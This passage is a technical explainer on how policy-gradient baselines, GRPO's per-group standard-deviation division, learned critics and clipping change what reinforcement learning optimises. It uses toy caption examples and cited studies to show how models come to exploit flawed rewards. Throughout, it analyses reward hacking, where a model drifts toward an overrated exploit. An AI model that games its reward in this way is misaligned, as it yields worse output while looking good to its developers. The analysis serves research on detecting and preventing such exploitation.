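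A baseline of 1.1 lies between the two highest rewards. With this baseline, drawing A lowers A's logit by 0.1, drawing B lowers B's by 0.75, and drawing C raises C's by 0.5. Every draw makes C more probable, so by Chung and colleagues' theorem, the policy ends up always writing C.

Without a baseline, the result depends on the early draws. If the model draws A first, A's probability jumps from 50% to 73%. A second draw of A takes it to 84%, and multiplying the probabilities of all the draws gives a chance of about 24% that the model never writes anything but A. Drawing C first is less likely but more decisive, because the natural gradient divides by C's small probability. C jumps from 10% to 98%, and from there the model has about a 95% chance of never writing anything else. (The ordinary gradient would raise C only to 20%.)

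For each caption, the table gives the chance of writing it on every draw without a baseline, the chance of ending on it with a baseline of 1.1, and its intended quality for the website and for the writing tool.

| Caption | No baseline: writes only this | Baseline 1.1: ends on this | Intended quality, website | Intended quality, writing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 4% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
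| C | 10% | 100% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The other 62% of runs without a baseline write at least two different captions.

Without a baseline, a run for the website that commits to A avoids the exploit by luck, and one that commits to C is stuck with it. For the writing tool, a run that commits to A misses the best caption. The chances of committing to A or C are the same for both purposes because they depend only on the starting probabilities, the proxy rewards, the step size and the baseline.

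A developer who removed the baseline, trained once and got caption A might conclude that removing the baseline had fixed the metric, but training again with a different random seed could produce caption C.

The usual remedy for early commitment would make training more likely to end at the exploit. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient converges to the arm with the highest expected reward under any bounded baseline, provided the training program draws every arm often enough and corrects for drawing from a distribution other than the policy. In the caption example, that arm is C, the exploit.

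## Whether faster and steadier optimisation brings exploitation sooner

A training run that stops early enough may never reach the exploit, so it matters whether a baseline makes the run reach it sooner. The answer depends on how one measures "sooner".

### Updates, samples and distance

A developer can count the updates before the exploit becomes common, or the outputs that the model had to sample. A third measure is how far the policy has moved from the starting model, usually as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

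KL(π‖π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))],

where π₀ is the starting model and the average is over outputs drawn from the trained policy π. It is zero if the two policies are identical. If the trained policy gives each output it writes twice its old probability, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Whether exploitation comes sooner can depend on whether training is measured in updates or samples. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of outputs that all have the same reward, so some training programs discard such groups and sample again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that this filter leaves the average reward drift per sample unchanged. If half of all groups would be discarded, the filter doubles the average drift per update, but each update also needs twice as many samples. An exploit would then appear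 after half as many updates but the same number of samples.

Larger groups involve a similar trade-off. They should give a less noisy baseline, but they allow fewer updates from the same amount of experience. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested GRPO with groups of 8 to 128 on classical reinforcement learning tasks, and groups of 8 generally did best.

### Where the extra speed comes from

With plain gradient steps of a fixed size α, one update raises the average proxy reward by α|∇J_r|² to first order in α, with or without a baseline. Noise enters at second order. If κ is the largest curvature of the objective, a standard bound guarantees an average gain of at least

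α|∇J_r|² − (κα²/2) E[|g|²],

where g is the gradient estimate from one draw. The step size that maximises this guarantee is |∇J_r|² / (κE[|g|²]). In the three-caption example, E[|g|²] is 0.4477 without a baseline and 0.0498 with the mean reward as baseline, so the best step is nine times larger with the baseline. The guaranteed gain per update is also nine times larger. This is only a bound, but it shows how less noise lets a developer take larger steps.

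Many developers get part of this increase automatically. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's typical size, which includes noise. With the mean-reward baseline, the typical gradient size for the logit of caption C, the broken fragment, falls from 0.35 to 0.11, while the average gradient stays at +0.038. Adam would therefore raise C's logit about three times as fast at the same nominal learning rate.

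A better baseline can also reduce the number of samples needed. *The Optimal Token Baseline* reports that its method, with groups of 4 samples, matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens.

Steadier training also makes runs less likely to collapse. An earlier post on the same method describes training Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems with tools. The runs with other baselines learned for a while, then collapsed as their gradients surged. The run with the new baseline continued and reached a higher score on AIME25, a set of competition problems. If the reward is flawed, the extra training in a stable run also gives an exploit more time to spread.

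### Two captions with exact gradients

A model with only two captions isolates the effect of speed. The complete caption, A, has a proxy reward of 1.0. The exploit, C, has a proxy reward of 1.2 and probability p, so its margin is δ = 0.2. Suppose training uses the exact expected gradient, so there is no noise.

1. The mean reward is 1.0 + δp. C is above it by δ(1 − p), and A is below it by δp.
2. The expected gradient for each logit is the caption's probability times its advantage, which is +δp(1 − p) for C and −δp(1 − p) for A. The gap between the two logits therefore grows at a rate of 2δp(1 − p).
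3. With two captions, a small increase in the gap raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase.
4. Multiplying the two rates gives dp/dt = 2δp²(1 − p)², where t is the number of updates times the step size.

Integrating this from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 gives a training time of about 54.1/δ, or 270 when δ is 0.2. That is 2,700 updates at a step size of 0.1 and 540 at 0.5.

| Probability of C | Updates, step 0.1 | Updates, step 0.5 | Proxy reward | Intended quality | KL from start |
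|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10% | 2,370 | 470 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 2,700 | 540 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 3,040 | 610 | 1.18 | 0.28 | 3.82 |
| 99% | 5,410 | 1,080 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 4.50 |

The last three columns apply to both runs. They pass through the same policies, and one simply gets there five times sooner.

The effect on the finished model depends on when the developer stops training. After 540 updates, the faster run writes C half the time and the slower one about 1.3% of the time. If both runs instead stop when the proxy reward reaches 1.10, or at the same KL divergence, they end with the same policy.

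Faster optimisation also leaves developers less time to notice exploitation. C takes a long time to reach 10%, because a rare caption contributes little to the gradient, but it then spreads quickly. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 660 updates in the slower run and 130 in the faster one. A developer who reads samples every 200 updates would see the change in progress in the slower run, but in the faster run the whole change could happen between two checks.

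The update rule can matter more than the step size. The natural gradient does not scale the update to a caption by that caption's probability, so in this model it would raise C's probability from 1% to 50% in a training time of 23 instead of 270.

In the two-caption model, training can only make the captions worse, since A is already good. Adding back the vague caption B makes the model more realistic. Suppose A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Solving the same equations numerically, we find that the average intended quality rises from 0.72 to a peak of about 0.86 at a training time of about 19, because the model first learns to stop writing B. At that point C has a probability of 13%. Quality then falls back to 0.72 by a time of 45, although the proxy reward rises throughout.

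| | Proxy reward, step 0.1 | Proxy reward, step 0.5 | Quality, step 0.1 | Quality, step 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 updates | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| After 100 updates | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

So the faster run improves the captions sooner but also ruins them sooner. A developer comparing the two runs would be right to prefer the larger step after 30 updates and wrong to prefer it after 100.

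### Why perfect gradients can still be slow

Shang and colleagues study this noiseless case more generally. They assume a single prompt, a policy whose logits are linear functions of fixed features, and infinitesimal steps along the exact gradient of the proxy reward, which amounts to perfect variance reduction. Real networks are far more complicated, but the theory shows which reward errors do damage even without noise.

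When outputs share no features, an output's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Because the average reward only rises, an overrated output that starts below the average keeps a negative advantage and does little harm. This can fail when outputs share features, because raising one output's logit can also raise another's.

Errors on improbable outputs also matter little, at least for a while. Shang and colleagues compare training on the proxy with training on the true reward when the two differ only on a rare set of outputs. The policies stay within a total variation distance of ε (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs) up to time T if the rare set's starting probability is at most

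2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest reward error and B the length of the longest feature vector. One might have thought rare exploits were harmless only because the model seldom samples them. The result holds with exact gradients, where every possible output counts, so the low probability itself limits the effect.

The formula is very conservative, however. With B = 1, an error of 1, a starting probability of 1% and ε = 0.05, it guarantees closeness only up to a time of 0.23, while in the two-caption model an exploit that starts at 1% takes about a thousand times as long to reach even 10%. The protection eventually ends, and larger steps reach that point in fewer updates.

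Training with exact gradients can also stall for a long time near a mediocre output. Suppose the best output is much rarer than a mediocre one that scores above the average. The mediocre output's logit grows faster at first, despite its smaller advantage, because its probability is higher. The best output loses probability until the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre one, and there the gradient nearly vanishes. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long compared with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest reward, so an error in the reward can speed up training.

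When the reward is misspecified, a delay in optimising it can be beneficial. Suppose a website's best caption, A, scores second to caption C on the metric. If C starts out rare enough, the same mechanism holds the policy near A, and the delay protects the captions' quality. This happens in the two-caption model, where C spends 237 of its first 270 units of time rising from 1% to 10%.

Shang and colleagues saw signs of stalling in ordinary training too. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier to satisfy at the start, giving half credit for each could leave the model satisfying only the easier one. Rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it to satisfy both.

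The evidence for the claim about improbable outputs is weaker. The experiments used 13 reward models to train four language models and tested which accuracy measures predicted the improvement. Ignoring errors on low-scoring outputs usually made the predictions better, but giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help.

Moya and colleagues also remove the noise and ask when wrong answers make up a growing share of the answers a verifier accepts. Let q be that share, and let s_H, s_G and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the accepted wrong answers, the correct answers and the rejected answers. With exact gradients, the share grows if and only if

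(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q.

With one correct, one wrongly accepted and one rejected answer, each with its own logit, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. The wrong answer's share of accepted answers then grows only if it is already more than half. If it is less than half, exact training makes the accepted answers more accurate, even though the verifier accepts both correct and wrong ones. In a neural network, answers share parameters, so the first term may be positive and wrong answers may grow from a small share.

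### Proxy and gold scores against distance

The classic measurements of this rise and fall come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced costly human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they call the gold reward. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-style policies against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

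As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold reward under reinforcement learning by

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell off more slowly. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The number of updates does not appear in the formula, which says how far the policy can usefully move but not how soon it gets there.

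Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of updates, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. A method that moved the policy along the same curve three times as fast would therefore reach the peak in about a third of the updates. We can only assume that it would follow the same curve, because Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and did not compare baselines.

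"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach the same proxy reward, and far more before gold reward began to fall. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. The paper concludes that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between different methods, which is a reason for caution about comparing two baselines by KL alone.

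The rise and fall also occurs outside PPO, in methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data used to train its proxy reward model. Their theory limits the gain in gold reward to roughly the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons. Beyond a budget of about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the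 best gold reward grew about as predicted, although a plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. If this is right, the data determine how far the policy can usefully move, and a less noisy gradient can only help it get there sooner. However, the experiments used best-of-n sampling and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, leaving policy training to future work.

### More capable optimisers

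Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provide some of the evidence for the broader claim that better optimisers exploit flawed rewards more often. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly as the network grew.

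In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled onto the highway. Larger networks learned to stop it on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving fast but left its passengers stuck.

Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and they vary it through network size, training steps, action precision and observation quality. None of these is the noise in the gradient estimate, which is what a baseline reduces. A larger network may represent an exploit that a smaller one cannot, but a baseline does not change what the network can represent.

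Training for more steps is the closest match to reducing variance, because a less noisy run makes more progress per step. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues trained an agent on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued. Their results table lists what appears to be the same proxy as harmless when only the network grows, so a larger network and longer training do not always have the same effect.

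Gao and colleagues also found that policy size had little effect in their setting. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The two results are compatible because the tasks and the range of sizes differ, but "more capable" is too broad a term for predicting a baseline's effect.

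### Experiments that come close

A direct experiment would vary only the baseline, group size, batch size or step size, and track a gold score or human ratings alongside the proxy. Several published studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design, but none appears to match it, though one may exist.

Some studies measure the right outcome but keep the optimiser fixed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tracked a hidden safety reward for models of four sizes, but used groups of 4 and the same learning rate throughout. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) plotted gold reward against KL, also at a single learning rate.

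Other papers vary the optimiser but have no separate measure of quality. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares learning rates by the reward that training maximises. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) increased the batch size from 96 to 768 and found lower peak scores for both models, with a single run of each. Larger batches should give less noisy gradients, so this result suggests that less noise per update doesn't guarantee faster progress.

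*ReDit* (2025) deliberately adds random noise to the reward. Like other scoring noise, this raises only the variance, yet the paper reports better convergence, which it attributes to the model exploring more. If so, the model could also find an exploit sooner in a noisier run, since it can only learn to repeat an exploit it has sampled.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found higher accuracy with larger groups. It also found exploitation in GRPO when the KL penalty was small. The models gave shorter answers, sometimes with no reasoning, that still earned the reward. But this behaviour appeared when the researchers changed the penalty, not the group size, so it does not show how noise affects exploitation.

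Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that gradient size correlated with the reward model's accuracy during training. Steering training towards flatter regions, where gradients are small, kept the reward model more accurate, and the resulting answers scored better in GPT-judged evaluations. A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so it does not steer training towards flatter regions.

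### Whether noise wastes distance

Lower variance may also make exploitation less of a problem. Noise moves the policy too, mostly in directions unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes increase KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. A less noisy run might therefore gain more quality per unit of KL.

The effect is easy to estimate if the expected gradient stays roughly constant. After n updates with step size α, the average squared distance the parameters have moved is

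α²(n²|∇J_r|² + nV),

where V is the gradient variance. The steady push adds up in one direction, so its part grows with n². The noise partly cancels, so its part grows only with n. Near the starting model, KL grows roughly with this squared distance, though some directions count more than others.

At the start of the three-caption example, V is about 16 times |∇J_r|² without a baseline and 0.9 times with the mean-reward baseline. After 10 updates, noise has added 160% to the squared distance that the steady push alone would produce if there is no baseline, and 9% if there is one. After 1,000 updates, both figures would be under 2%, so noise wastes distance mainly early on in this small example. Noise can move a language model in many more directions, and V can be a much larger multiple of |∇J_r|², so the waste could last far longer.

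A model's accuracy can change substantially even when its rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained language models on random rewards for 500 updates. Since such rewards average out, any change comes from noise or from side effects of the algorithm. With groups of 4, changes in accuracy ranged from −19.5 to +49.5 points. Five of 15 runs gained more than ten points, compared with none of 15 with groups of 8. An exploratory sweep did not show the same sharp difference, so the paper does not claim a general effect of group size.

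Less noise brings a policy closer to its target in at least some settings. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) separates the true gradient from the noise perpendicular to it. On a simple 100-armed bandit, its method removes most of the angle between the estimated and true gradients. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) trained models to match a specified distribution of texts rather than to maximise a reward. Adding a baseline lowered the gradient variance, and the models ended up closer to that distribution. In both cases, the target was what the researchers wanted. If the target is a flawed proxy, the same reduction in noise directs the policy more accurately towards the proxy.

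A better baseline wastes less KL distance on noise, but whether this improves quality depends on how much distance the developer allows. With exact gradients, the three-caption policy reaches its highest intended quality at a KL of about 0.27 nats and is back to its starting quality at 0.44. A noisy run stopped at 0.27 will probably have used some of that distance on useless changes and do worse. At 0.44, the noisy run may not have gone as far past the peak, so its captions could be better. A KL limit that worked well with a noisy estimator may therefore be too loose after a switch to a better baseline, because more of the same distance goes into raising the proxy.

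## Normalisation, clipping and critics that do change the objective

The baseline proof does not cover the other steps that training programs usually add to steady the updates. The proof applies when the program subtracts a number that does not depend on the sampled output and the outputs come from the current policy. Three common steps break one of these conditions: dividing the advantage by a standard deviation, replacing the reward with a critic's prediction, and clipping updates on reused samples. Even an ordinary group mean breaks the first condition if the outputs' rewards depend on one another.

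### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

In the original GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the whole advantage, including the part that comes from the reward. Dividing by the exact standard deviation σ(x) of a prompt's rewards, instead of the group's estimate, would keep the direction of that prompt's expected gradient but change the direction of the average over prompts, because it would weight each prompt by 1/σ(x).

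For rewards of 0 or 1, we can work out what training maximises instead. Let p be the probability that a verifier accepts the model's answer to one prompt.

1. The mean reward is p, and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)).
2. Without the division, the prompt's expected gradient is ∇p.
3. With the division, it is ∇p / √(p(1−p)).
4. The derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1−p)), so by the chain rule line 3 is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

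*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) both show that plain policy gradient maximises the average of p over prompts, while GRPO with large groups approximately maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p.

Both functions rise with p, so a model that could get every answer accepted would maximise both. Real models share parameters between prompts, so raising p on one prompt can lower it on another. The two objectives can then rank policies differently.

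| | p, prompt 1 | p, prompt 2 | Average p | Average 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.745 | 2.26 |
| Another policy | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 2.19 |

The arcsine is steepest near 0 and 1, so its value rises more when a success rate goes from 90% to 99% than when one goes from 50% to 65%.

Group size affects how strongly GRPO reweights prompts. Davis and Recht give an exact formula for finite groups. The table, calculated from that formula, shows how much a small change in p counts compared with the same change at p = 50%.

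| Success probability | Groups of 2 | Groups of 8 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 10% or 90% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In a group of two, there is no update if both answers get the same reward. Otherwise, one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1. Dividing by the standard deviation only doubles every update, so the objective is still p. In a group of eight, a prompt with p = 1% usually gets no accepted answers and therefore no update. When exactly one answer is accepted, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, however rare such answers are. The arcsine therefore exaggerates the reweighting at the group sizes many developers use.

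Very hard prompts don't dominate training, even as p approaches 0, because ∇p is small when p is close to 0 or 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues write the update as the average gradient for accepted answers minus the average for rejected ones, multiplied by p(1−p) without the division and by √(p(1−p)) with it. By that measure, a prompt with p = 1% has about 1/25 the weight of one with p = 50% without the division, and about 1/5 with it.

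Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by σ, the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, gives each prompt a suitable step size. They prove, for a simplified model in which each question has one correct answer, that the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to its reward variance. Larger steps are therefore safe on prompts with low variance, and dividing by σ provides them. If prompts also don't interfere with each other, their guarantee for GRPO is better than the one for plain policy gradient when σ, averaged over prompts and training, is below 0.4 (its maximum is 0.5). In their experiments on mathematics problems, the division helped models with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the results with and without it were not statistically distinguishable.

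This argument is about speed, and the extra speed may not require a different objective. Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, which samples prompts in proportion to their reward standard deviation and keeps the expected update aligned with the full gradient. IS-GRPO still had a small lead at 7 billion parameters. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling of p over p itself, and expect the best choice to vary by task.

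When the verifier makes mistakes, p is only the chance that it accepts a response. A prompt can have a low p because the problem is hard and the model seldom solves it, or because the verifier accepts only an exploit that the model seldom writes. The division gives the prompt the same extra weight in either case.

With more than two possible rewards, the division can also change the direction of the gradient for a single prompt. In the three-caption example, the expected gradient of the proxy reward raises the logit of the complete caption A by 0.090 and that of C, the broken fragment, by 0.038, or 42% as much. With the division and groups of two samples, the higher-scoring caption gets +1 and the other −1, however close their scores. The average updates become +0.15 for A, −0.24 for B and +0.09 for C, so C rises 60% as much as A. Training now depends on how often a caption outscores another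 sample, regardless of the margin.

### Full-sized updates from tiny differences

The two-caption model used earlier to study speed shows how much this can matter. Caption A scores 1.0, the exploit C scores 1.0 + δ, and C has probability p.

1. The standard deviation of the reward is δ√(p(1−p)).
2. C's advantage is δ(1−p) before the division and √((1−p)/p) after it. The margin δ has cancelled.
3. Repeating the earlier derivation with this advantage gives dp/dt = 2(p(1−p))^(3/2).

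Integrating from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 gives a training time of about 9.8 for any δ. The last column of the table uses the average update for groups of eight. Training is slower there because, while C is rare, most groups contain no C.

| Margin δ | No division | Exact standard deviation | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 270 | 9.8 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 5,400 | 9.8 | 22 |
| 0.0001 | 540,000 | 9.8 | 22 |

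A margin of 0.0001 might only be a quirk of a reward model. It would hardly affect a run of normal length without the division, but dividing by the standard deviation makes C take over as fast as if the metric had overrated C by 0.2. If the margin reflects a real difference in quality, the division helps the model learn it. Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this limits the effect only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

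Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, ran into this problem when training Qwen3 language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Completing a task earned 10 and failing earned 0. Successes were rare at first, so Wang added a small reward for predicting the next observation. At each step, the model received c times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These rewards add up to at most c over an episode, so with c at 0.1 they could never exceed a hundredth of the reward for one success.

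That looks safe, but when every episode in a group fails, the prediction reward can supply most of the differences between them. Writing s for the accuracy term, s̄ for its mean in the group and σ_s for its standard deviation, the normalised advantage is then

(c·s − c·s̄) / (c·σ_s) = (s − s̄) / σ_s,

which no longer contains c. Wang tried c at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. Advantages in the failed groups reached about 7 to 9 in all three runs, and each run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The collapsed models predicted their observations perfectly and used up all 50 steps without completing the task. (A small penalty for invalid actions also varied within groups, so c cancels only while the prediction reward outweighs it.)

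| 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Same, leaving out groups in which every episode failed | 39.6% |
| Same, subtracting the group mean without dividing | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |

Removing only the division prevented the collapse, although the prediction reward then brought no measurable benefit. Switching the division off after a collapse did not reverse it. Training with the same prediction reward also did not collapse under PPO, the leave-one-out method or REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This suggests that dividing within each group caused the collapse.

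Most of Wang's runs used one random seed, and the main comparisons all used Qwen3 models, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence. But all eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the unmodified division failed. The combined reward misranked almost nothing, because a success earned at least a hundred times as much as any amount of prediction, but the division made the small prediction reward most of the training signal.

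Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that when a prompt's outputs earn nearly equal rewards, the gradients are still sizeable but carry almost no useful signal. They rank prompts by reward variance and train on those with the most. This would tend to discard groups whose scores differ by 0.0001, but not those containing an exploit that scores far above the other outputs, because the variance is highest when the exploit makes up half the outputs. Choosing prompts this way also changes their weights, so it too changes the objective.

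### Overconfident predictions

Dividing can turn a sound reward into a bad target when the outcome depends partly on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest for a model that states the true probability.

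The synthetic test had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate, and a minimal model that chose one of 99 probabilities. In a second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a particular gene in a real biological experiment would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The table gives the calibration error (the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred) and the accuracy (counting a prediction above 50% as "yes").

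| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the synthetic test, the model trained with GRPO predicted 99% when the true rate was above 50% and 1% when it was below. Accuracy was about the same for all the methods, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Removing the division fixed the extreme predictions.

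For example, suppose an event occurs 70% of the time and a group contains two of the model's predictions, 70% and 99%. The 99% prediction scores higher by 0.35 if the event occurs, and the 70% prediction scores higher by 3.40 if it doesn't. On average, the correct prediction, 70%, leads by 0.3 × 3.40 − 0.7 × 0.35, or about 0.78. After the division, the higher score becomes +1 and the lower −1, so the lead is 2 whether or not the event occurs. The 99% prediction scores higher 70% of the time, so it now leads on average by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8.

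For a given prompt, the standard deviation depends on the same chance event as the reward, so it is no longer a fixed factor. In Bereket and Leskovec's approximation for larger groups, GRPO divides the rewards by one standard deviation when the event occurs and by another when it does not. Once most predictions are above 50%, rewards vary more when the event does not occur. Dividing by this larger standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, so predictions become more extreme and the penalty shrinks further.

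### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Subtracting the group mean can change the objective even without the division. Some developers reward an output for differing from the others in its group, to stop the model from giving everyone the same answer. Changing one output then changes the others' rewards, and therefore its own baseline, so the proof no longer applies.

With two outputs, the bonus disappears completely. Suppose their qualities are q₁ and q₂, and both earn a bonus d for being different. Subtracting the mean reward from the first output's reward leaves

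(q₁ + d) − ½(q₁ + d + q₂ + d) = ½(q₁ − q₂).

Two different good answers therefore have advantages of zero, exactly like two copies of one good answer.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) works out the general case in which an output's reward depends on the other outputs in its group. To raise the group's average reward, training should credit an output with its own reward plus its full effect on the others' rewards. Subtracting the mean of a group of G outputs, or using the leave-one-out baseline, instead multiplies the effect on the others by −1/(G−1), so an output gains credit by lowering their rewards. A bonus for differences between pairs keeps only (G−2)/(2(G−1)) of its proper weight, which is zero for groups of two, a third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight. Developers can sometimes compensate by raising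 the bonus, such as by tripling it for groups of four, but no increase helps with groups of two.

The researchers tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, with a reward for matching that country's distribution of answers. The table gives the squared error on held-out questions, without division by the standard deviation.

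| Training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 0.131 | | |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

The untrained model's error was 0.197. Subtracting the mean reward of a group of two outputs made the model settle on the most common answer, which left it much further from the survey results than before training. Larger groups reduced the error, but it stayed more than twice that of Team-GRPO, the correction Gao, Shi and colleagues propose. Team-GRPO credits each output with the group's total reward, minus a baseline computed as if that output were absent. The baseline no longer depends on the output, so the proof applies again.

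In this experiment, the group's average reward directly measured how closely the model matched the surveys. The error came from the baseline.

### Critics that replace the reward

Instead of only subtracting a critic's prediction from the measured reward, some methods also use its predictions in place of that reward. The simplest version gives each word an advantage equal to

v(after the word) − v(before the word),

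where v is the critic's prediction of the final score. The prediction before the word is a valid baseline. The prediction after the word depends on which word the model samples and takes the place of the reward, so on average the update raises the critic's prediction.

Many PPO programs use generalised advantage estimation, which mixes measured and predicted rewards according to a setting between 0 and 1. At 1, with no discounting, the program uses the full measured reward and the critic supplies only a baseline. Bereket and Leskovec used the unbiased form of this method, so their well-calibrated PPO results do not show that other settings are safe. At 0.95, the measured reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, for a word with 100 more words to come, and the critic's predictions make up most of the rest.

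A critic that predicted the average future reward perfectly would leave the expected gradient unchanged, but errors that differ between outputs act like reward errors. Suppose a program scored the three captions with a critic trained on few examples of C, and the critic predicted 0.7 for C instead of 1.2. The average update for C's logit would be 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.77) = −0.007, so training would happen to suppress the fragment. If the critic instead predicted C's score correctly but gave the vague caption B 1.2 instead of 0.5, the average update for B's logit would be 0.4 × (1.2 − 1.10) = +0.04. Training would then raise B, although updates based on either the proxy reward or the intended quality would lower it.

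Improving the critic would remove both errors. But the critic learns from proxy rewards, so correcting its prediction for C would also make training promote C again.

### Clipping and reused samples

Sampling text is slow, so PPO and GRPO often make several updates on one batch. After the first update, the outputs come from an older version of the policy, which breaks the proof's condition that they come from the current one. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio of current to old probabilities, but they also clip the ratio to prevent large changes to the policy. With the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, an output with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

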